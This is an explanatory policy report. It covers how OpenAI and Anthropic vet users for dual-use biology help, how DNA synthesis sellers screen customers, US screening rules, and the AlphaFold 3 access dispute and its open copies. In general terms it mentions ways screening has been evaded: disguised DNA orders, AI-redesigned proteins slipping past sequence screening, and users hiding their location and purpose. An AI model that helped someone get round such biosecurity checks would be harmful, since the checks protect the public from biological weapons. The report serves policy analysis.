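# Should AI providers verify identity before giving advanced biology assistance?

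## How OpenAI and Anthropic vet users for advanced biology help

Dual-use biology is research or knowledge that serves medicine but could also help someone make a biological weapon. The lab work for both purposes often looks the same. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they hope to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could therefore ask the same question, word for word, about growing a virus or purifying a toxin.

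A provider can check requests, usually with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers in a restricted area so that the provider can block them or send them to a weaker model. A classifier covers every user and needs no personal data. But it can't distinguish a well-intentioned request from a malicious one with the same text, so it has to block or allow both.

The alternative is to check the person. Identity verification means checking that users are who they say they are, for example by a government ID. This alone does not show their profession, purpose or intent, so AI companies add elements of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to establish who a customer is and what they want the service for, and to watch for activity that does not fit. Tiered access means requiring stronger proof of legitimacy for riskier capabilities. A trusted access programme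 is an AI company's own scheme for relaxing safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both have such programmes for biology.

### Do the models add anything?

The case for vetting depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available sources already provide. If a model only gives information found in textbooks, checking users' identities delays researchers without making anyone safer.

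Anthropic says its current models can help with biology well beyond what textbooks offer. According to the company, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. Anthropic concluded from its own capability assessments that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It is concerned about states as well as amateurs, and cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

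The best controlled experiment so far gave a much less alarming result, though with older models and less skilled people. One of the experimenters explained why they ran it in an account published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working laboratory skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research organisation Active Site, tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic material. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the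 internet plus the leading models at the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the trial was investigator-blinded to guard against the experimenters' expectations biasing the results.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone, or four people against five, with about 77 in each group. The difference was nowhere near statistically significant (P = 0.759). The results show that AI did not turn laypeople into virologists in the summer of 2025, but the groups were so small that even twice as many finishers in the AI group as in the other would not have reached significance. Active Site also points to a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, since the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures.

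The results were different for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems relevant to biosecurity. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with AI did significantly better than those with only the internet, and better than experts. The two results are compatible if the models help more with knowledge than with hands-on skill.

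Neither study tested anything like Fable 5, which came out about a year after the models in the Active Site trial. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluations placed 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic's safeguards at the time aimed mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons. The worry about the 2026 models is that they can help people who already know what they are doing, and a trial of novices cannot show whether they do. This worry matters for the design of identity checks because skilled people tend to have degrees, employers and laboratory addresses.

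### OpenAI: checking the institution

OpenAI launched its first vetting scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after the 2025 release of ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for users. OpenAI acknowledges on the program's page that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, so it lets select institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. It assesses each institution's biosafety and security controls and intended use of the models. It still blocks output associated with weaponization or other acute risks, and still monitors for abuse. Only institutions that already have a service agreement can apply, and they must request an application through their account representative.

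OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research, in April 2026, at first to qualified organisations in the United States. Rosalind Biodefense followed in May. According to OpenAI's *Request access* form, an organisation applying for the GPT-Rosalind research preview must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must also have processes for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a designated person responsible for safety. Only people with a defined and approved need may use the model, and the organisation must be able to withdraw their access promptly.

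The person who submits the form then confirms their identity with a government ID and supplies basic business information. This check ties a real person to the application, but OpenAI has to judge from the rest of the file whether the organisation's laboratory is well run and whether its project is what the applicant describes.

OpenAI has since divided Rosalind into two tiers, Discovery and Research, which it describes in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. An organisation with Discovery access must pass a further, harder review to move up to Research, where OpenAI monitors users less strictly.

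Admission takes several steps:

- A verified member with authority to represent the organisation applies, completes the organisational verification and describes the research and its intended use.
- After OpenAI's review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation.
- The organisation then decides which of its own approved people can select the model. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research starts switched off for a two-week preview, during which administrators can enable it for approved users.

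Approval covers internal work by authorised staff. They may not share credentials, and the organisation may not offer the model to outsiders through its own product or service. For university laboratories in the United States, the principal investigator or a designated lab lead applies separately through the Rosalind Academic Plan. One laboratory's approval does not extend to other departments, even if their staff have email addresses from the same university.

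OpenAI has a third scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, for organisations that want its mainline models rather than Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must supply verifiable proof of their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The application form does not mention a government ID. Applicants' research purpose must also be consistent with their institution's mission. Acceptable purposes include vaccine development, genomics, supervised teaching and due diligence on life-science companies.

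OpenAI relies heavily on its contract with the customer. The customer warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct and baseline controls on insider risk. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. The customer must name someone to oversee use of the programme and respond to insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. False information on the form is a material breach, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Customers must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from use that violates the terms, except for government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this.

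These clauses address misuse by real employees of legitimate institutes, which an ID check does not. Their effectiveness depends on the institute, because the 24-hour deadline matters only if someone there notices a problem and is willing to report it.

### Anthropic: blocking first, admitting later

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. HLTH (2026) reported that when a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had the same underlying architecture but some relaxed safeguards. Only selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for vetted organisations, could use it. The rerouting of biology and chemistry questions drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers,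 according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Anthropic had expected the frustration. A classifier can flag harmless questions or miss dangerous ones, and tuning it to avoid both errors takes time. The company started with a very broad classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The broad version covered clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and, as a wide safety margin, requests that were almost certainly benign.

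On 7 August Anthropic changed its classifier to let through more benign biology requests. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from allowed content, and described the benign uses in detail. It took comments from experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model, by now Opus 5, fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolbook biology should see the largest difference, and clinicians also get more help.

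The figure counts how often the fallback happened across Anthropic's products. Working biologists gained much less from the change, because Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design behind the classifier. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Checking requests can't go much further than this. Better rules can separate a patient's question from a virologist's, but the question doesn't contain the information needed to tell one virologist from another.

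Anthropic moved towards collecting that information over the following weeks. On 27 August it announced discounted team plans for scientists, which require a verified principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, and credits of up to $50,000 per project. Passing that check gave scientists more usage but no extra biological capability. Biologists remained on Opus-class models while the company set up an access programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. In early September the Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracked the documents. Anthropic announced it publicly on 17 September. That same week the company opened an AI-powered biology lab (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*), so it now decides which researchers get access in a field where it also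 works.

The programme gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology-related work. It has two kinds of grant, Standard Use and High-risk Use. Life scientists can now apply through the verification programme for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the restricted line, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Earlier Mythos models had reached only a small set of organisations, and Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time under US export controls.

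Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a successful applicant gets that model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's benchmark figures give a rough idea of how much difference this makes. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. The restrictions therefore have little effect on most scientific work. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic lists 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable. The cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off. This close result suggests that an Opus model is a safe fallback in this area only while its safeguards work, and it helps explain why the verification programme covers Opus and Sonnet as well as Mythos.

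Monitoring continues after approval. By default, customers using Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For organisations that cannot accept this, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in their own infrastructure.

### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's September threat report, published a week before the verification programme opened to applicants, is directly relevant to whether such programmes can work. It covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that five of the cases involved biological research that could have supported weapons development, and that Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The users in all five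 cases were working with older, more widely available Claude models rather than Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic says the users it blocked over possible bioweapons research were scientists. They concealed where they were connecting from and what their work was for, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which adds that an individual biology request can look perfectly legitimate. Anthropic withheld the names, institutions, countries and biological agents. One reason, according to The New York Times's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, was that it was still unsure of the researchers' aims.

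This case is a good argument for identity checks, because the concealment worked for a while on a service that didn't require users to prove who and where they were before getting biology help. Under terms like those for Rosalind, the same people would have needed a verifiable institution, an official document and final approval from a verified owner or administrator of the institution's account. Some would presumably have given up, and the others would have left a record. Restricting access by country would also have caught more of them, but it would have been less fair to honest researchers in the same countries.

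But the case also shows the limits of such checks. These people had real expertise, and some may have had posts at real institutions, which is what a vetting programme looks for. An ID check would not have shown what they intended, since Anthropic could not be sure of this even after reading their requests and investigating them. Anthropic detected them from a pattern of activity over time, which is the monitoring half of KYC, and did so without first verifying anyone's identity. On this evidence, a provider that checked documents at entry and then relaxed both its safeguards and its monitoring could be less able to catch a skilled user than it was before.

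In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary published the same day, Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails. Another provider could see the same pattern and do nothing.

### How the two approaches differ

OpenAI has a separate product line for biologists and a second scheme for its mainline models. It relies heavily on the customer's institution, which chooses the users, monitors them, reports on them within a day and carries part of the legal risk. This suits a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department, but it is a heavy burden for a four-person start-up, and a scientist with no organisation behind them has no obvious way to get access.

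Anthropic offers the public and vetted biologists the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Its classifier matters more to ordinary users than any equivalent in the Rosalind programme, because when it wrongly flags a legitimate question, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also makes access to Mythos conditional on being able to see the traffic, which it retains for 30 days. OpenAI offers enterprise data protections with Rosalind, but approval does not automatically bring zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts.

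An applicant's purpose is the hardest thing to verify, and under its published terms OpenAI starts from the applicant's own description of it. For the mainline tier, OpenAI compares that description with the institution's mission. A virology institute that asks for help with virology will pass this test even if some of its staff are dishonest. After that, OpenAI depends on monitoring and on the institute's own staff.

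## Customer screening by DNA sellers and US policy on AI providers

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have been checking orders and customers for about twenty years, and their experience shows some of what AI companies can expect. A laboratory sends a seller the genetic sequence it wants, and the seller makes the DNA and ships it. The danger became widely known in 2002, when three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without using any live virus. Sellers then began screening orders voluntarily, years before the US government published any guidance (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026).

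### How a seller screens an order

Sellers make two checks. The first is sequence screening, in which software compares the ordered DNA, and the proteins it would encode, with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the "best match" rule, part of US guidance since 2010, the software looks for the closest known match to each stretch of the order. If that match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, and nothing harmless matches equally well, the stretch is usually called a sequence of concern, and the seller has to follow up.

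The second check, customer screening, is meant to establish whether the buyer is legitimate. Under a protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009, members collect each customer's institution, shipping address, country, phone number and email, and compare names with national databases. When someone orders a sequence from a regulated pathogen, the seller also verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for. A human expert then accepts the order, refuses it, or accepts it subject to further checks on the customer.

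The IGSC has since tightened these rules. Its members have promised since 2017 to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories. The 2024 version advises sellers to consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent, and to employ people who can understand the research. Members may not sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers who will not identify the final user.

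The guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is similar. Its 2023 version advises sellers to verify every customer's identity, but their legitimacy only when an order contains a sequence of concern. A companion guide lists warning signs such as an unclear identity, a proposed use that does not fit the buyer's job title, and unusual payment or shipping arrangements. If the customer's answers to questions don't resolve the concern, the seller should contact the FBI. The 2010 version already allowed scientists with no institution or publications to give references. HHS rejected requests for a list of approved customers, which it considered impractical, and for a right to appeal refused orders.

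Purpose has always been the weaker part of the check. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on the 2010 guidance, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials had to determine what people were ordering and with what intent. They built lists and screens to check the orders but, he says, did much less to assess intent.

### How well the checks work

In an early test in 2006, a reporter for The Guardian bought a piece of the smallpox genome using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. The piece was 78 base pairs long, out of about 185,000 in the full genome, and scientists had helped to make it as harmless as possible. Sellers did not normally screen sequences that short, but customer screening could have caught the order, because looking up the company or the address would have given the seller good reason to ask questions.

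Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results of a much larger test in 2024. With the FBI's approval, the researchers placed simply disguised orders with 38 DNA sellers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people. Thirty-six of the sellers shipped the fragments.

This was mainly a failure of sequence screening, but it also exposed a weakness in customer screening. Most sellers ask about a buyer's purpose only after their software flags a sequence, so if the software misses it, the buyer has to pass only the basic identity check. The result therefore supports checking every buyer more closely. It is weaker evidence on whether sellers can recognise a dishonest buyer, because the people behind these orders were real researchers with an honest purpose. Epstein and colleagues report that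 some biosecurity specialists also point out that buying fragments is only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that proteins redesigned by AI could escape the screening software that DNA sellers use. The team worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most of them. The finding strengthens the case for customer screening, because a check on the buyer doesn't depend on how the sequence is written. But the update weakens that case slightly, since it showed that sellers can improve sequence screening quickly without asking more of their customers.

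Both checks also depend on sellers choosing to make them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major sellers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known sellers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

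Some biosecurity specialists would prefer sellers not to be too open about their screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want bad actors to be unsure which sellers might let an order through, because otherwise a buyer who is refused by one seller can try the next.

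### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anthropic has moved to a position similar to the DNA sellers'. In its September threat report on the scientists it blocked, the company concluded that protecting this kind of content would require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). In two of the five cases, researchers had wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, which means enhancing a pathogen in the laboratory to study it. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern support substantial dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude were imminent.

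But a DNA seller has advantages that an AI company lacks. It ships a physical product, so even a buyer using a false name needs somewhere to receive a parcel. The order also contains the exact sequence the buyer wants, which the seller can compare with a database. There is no such reference list for questions about growing a virus. An AI model's answer is also easier to pass on, because anyone can copy and forward text, while copying DNA takes a laboratory and some skill.

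The number of requests also matters. When a DNA order raises a concern, an expert can read it, phone the customer and wait for a reply before the company ships anything. Sellers already find this expensive, and told HHS in a 2020 consultation that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs because DNA kept getting cheaper while expert staff did not. An AI company answers vast numbers of questions within seconds, most of them harmless, and couldn't have a person review each one that its classifier flags. It makes more sense for the company to vet an account once and then monitor its activity, which is roughly how the trusted access programmes work.

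An AI company has one advantage over a DNA seller, which is that it can see a user's questions build up into a project, while the seller sees only the orders a customer places with it. Someone who splits purchases among several sellers may never raise concern at any of them. The AI company loses much of this advantage if it deletes its records or if the user moves between services. IGSC members keep screening records for at least eight years, while Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days. The eight years come from the statute of limitations on a US law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful justification. An AI company would have privacy reasons not to keep conversations that long, but research projects often last longer than a month.

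Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, resemble AI models more closely than mail-order DNA does. The maker can check the buyer at the time of sale, but afterwards the buyer can make any DNA the machine is able to produce. HHS therefore advised makers in 2023 to vet customers, track the machines' use and build screening into them. Checking an AI customer once is likewise not enough, because the customer can keep making new requests.

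### US policy on DNA sellers

Most of the rules that directly bind DNA sellers cover particular dangerous materials. Federal regulations control who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, including some of their genetic material, and export rules restrict sales abroad. A 2004 law made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. A seller that supplies a controlled sequence to the wrong person may therefore be liable. But no federal law requires sellers to screen all orders, and the government has instead used research funding to get them to do so.

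President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI treated the misuse of synthetic DNA as one of the risks that AI could make worse, and directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write rules. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. According to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from companies that followed the framework.

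Under the framework, sellers were to screen each 200-nucleotide window of an order from April 2025 (a nucleotide is one letter of the genetic code). They could choose their own software, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They also had to verify that anyone buying a sequence of concern or a benchtop machine was legitimate, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the window was to shrink to 50 nucleotides from October 2026, and sellers were to look for short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous. Sellers only had to declare that they complied. The government had ordered technical standards and stress tests to check these declarations, but its agencies had not produced them when President Trump revoked Biden's order in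 January 2025.

Trump issued his own order on biological research on 5 May 2025. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, called for stronger enforcement, and sought to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. It also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner, since clearer legal authority would make it easier to regulate sellers outside federally funded research.

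The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that every institution with federal research funding use DNA sellers with robust sequence screening and customer verification, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on sellers' declarations. It also proposed a system for sellers to share data to identify fraudulent or malicious customers, which would help with buyers who go from one seller to another. The plan proposed that the government evaluate AI companies' most capable models for national security risks, including biological ones, but did not recommend that the companies verify their users.

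The replacement framework arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, reports that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. Suppliers must carry out know-your-customer verification, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records of screening and customer interactions for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

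New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The penalties fall on researchers, who can immediately lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The government will phase in the policy until October 2027.

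Biosecurity experts mostly approved of the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy doubted, however, that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt said the policy would make it harder to misuse DNA, but he regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers and still worried about buyers who split their orders among several sellers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that, for benchtop machines already in use, the policy only encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy them back.

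The policy could still affect buyers outside the federal system. A seller with customers both inside and outside that system may find it simpler to screen everyone, though it doesn't have to. Foreign sellers also have a reason to comply, because Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for about 30–40% of world purchases of synthetic DNA. But a seller with only private customers has little reason to take on the cost.

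Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Major US sellers support a law for the whole market, partly because careful companies now have to compete with careless ones. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills, cover every seller whoever the buyer is, and have the Department of Commerce issue binding rules within a year of enactment. It hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

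States have done less. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours sellers with safeguards, and legislators in California and New York have introduced broader screening bills.

### What binds AI providers

These DNA rules don't apply to companies that answer questions about biology. A seller will soon have to verify the identity of a federally funded virologist who orders a sequence of concern, under a system backed by federal testing. No federal or state rule appears to require an AI company to find out who is asking when the same virologist asks its model how to work with that sequence. Federal officials discuss risks with AI companies, but Bettelheim and Owens describe these consultations as voluntary.

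The newest federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026, but its commitments lack the force of law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Those standards could in principle cover who gets access to advanced biology help, but the commitments Reuters lists concern how the companies supervise themselves.

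State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

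SB 53 applies to biology because the catastrophic risks it covers include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer has to explain how it assesses and reduces that risk, but it can choose the method, such as a classifier, user vetting, or both. The law also requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that wrote identity checks into its framework would have a legal duty to carry them out, at least until it revised the document.

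The federal government has stronger powers over access, as the 2026 export controls on Claude Mythos 5 showed. To comply with such controls, a company may need to know its users' locations and perhaps their nationalities. Checking these is a form of identity check, but it serves a different purpose from vetting biologists and might not stop a dishonest researcher at an American university.

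## AlphaFold 3, protein designers and the problem of open models

OpenAI and Anthropic can choose who gets advanced biology help because they control the computers their models run on. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that predict or design proteins. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run them, so the developer can't check who uses them. Google DeepMind held back one of these tools, AlphaFold 3, in 2024, which started a dispute mostly about scientific publishing.

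### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a London company founded in 2021 to apply DeepMind's research to drug discovery, presented AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) reported an improvement of at least 50% over existing methods for interactions between proteins and other types of molecule.

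Scientists could download and adapt AlphaFold 2. With AlphaFold 3, they got only a free web server for non-commercial work and pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run. The server allowed ten predictions a day, later raised to 20, and accepted small molecules only from a fixed list, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, so a chemist could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

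Six days after publication, ten scientists sent *Nature* a letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that other researchers could not check the paper's claims or build on the work. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group expected it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that a paper disclosing so little belonged on a company website. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

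*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publishing AlphaFold 3 without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". A later editorial argued that journals should work with private companies, which fund most of the world's research and often don't publish it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that the journal seemed to have a double standard because it expects academics to provide their code.

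DeepMind gave way quickly. After the letter gathered more than 500 signatures, the company promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 and offered the weights to academics on request.

### Why DeepMind restricted it

Skipper's answer suggested that biosecurity was one reason for withholding the code, but DeepMind's own assessment gave little support for this. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published on launch day, concluded that the company could release the model safely and that the model did not materially increase risk compared with other available structure prediction tools. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and compared the model with public resources such as the Protein Data Bank, which already contains protein structures from viruses and other pathogens.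 The paper also noted that AlphaFold 3 can't design new proteins. An opinion piece in Undark noted that DeepMind had never explicitly cited biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

DeepMind did take one biosecurity measure, blocking a small number of viral protein sequences on the server. Griffin and colleagues presented this as a trial of how developers might screen requests to more powerful tools in future.

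The commercial reasons were clearer. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, for itself and with pharmaceutical partners. DeepMind described the web server as a way to support research while protecting its commercial interests, according to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*.

The conditions for getting the weights also protect a business, because applicants may not use the model commercially or use its output to train a similar one. On Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, they give their name, country, work email address and the website of a non-commercial organisation they belong to. The only question on a second page is whether they will share the weights within their organisation, according to Boston University's instructions for its researchers. Applicants don't have to say what they want to study, so a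 virologist and a plant biologist at the same university would submit much the same form. Each file carries an identifier linked to the request, which could help DeepMind trace a leaked copy.

Honest researchers still follow these rules. *Blitz* (2026) presents a method for making structure prediction faster and applies it to both AlphaFold 3 and an open model called Boltz-2. The Boltz-2 version is being released openly, but the AlphaFold 3 weights and the version derived from them will not be shared. Google DeepMind has put the AlphaFold 3 code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use and modify it, but the company still decides who gets the weights.

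### The open copies

Other groups had begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3 well before DeepMind released it. A preprint on Boltz-1, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appeared on 20 November 2024, nine days after DeepMind's release, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). Nine days is too short to build and train such a model, so its developers must have relied largely on the published description of AlphaFold 3. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* announced AlphaFold 3-level accuracy and the release of the code, weights and training data under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

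AlQuraishi's group also started from the pseudocode, but took longer. The group launched OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, and companies can use the model to develop drugs, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. OpenFold calls the model a preview and distributes it under the Apache 2.0 licence. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium also published the training data, and reported that the model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the prediction types it tested.

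ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed Protenix. Its earlier weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a model card by OFoldX. In a February 2026 paper, the developers presented Protenix-v1, which they describe as the first fully open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across diverse tests. Chai Discovery's Chai-1 is the same type of model.

These models differ widely in accuracy. In July 2026 the OpenDDE project tested several of them on 164 newly published structures of antibodies attached to their targets, which are difficult to predict and matter for drug development. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that the project's own open model predicted 66.4% of the contact surfaces acceptably, compared with 50.0% for Protenix-v1, 25.0% for Boltz-1, 21.9% for OpenFold3 and 16.7% for Chai-1. *Benchmarking open-source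 tools*, published two months earlier, still rated AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models for structure prediction.

The best closed system is now Isomorphic's IsoDDE. The OpenDDE project reports matching its accuracy, although the project's own analysis shows that OpenDDE is still less accurate on antibody predictions.

DeepMind's restrictions therefore held back other researchers for only about six months. But AlphaFold 3 was an easy model to copy, because DeepMind had published a detailed description of its method and competitors had no safety reason to hold back, since DeepMind had found no material risk. A developer that considered a model dangerous could also keep the method secret, which would slow others down but could not stop them from working out a similar method themselves. One capable group willing to publish the result would be enough to undo everyone else's restrictions.

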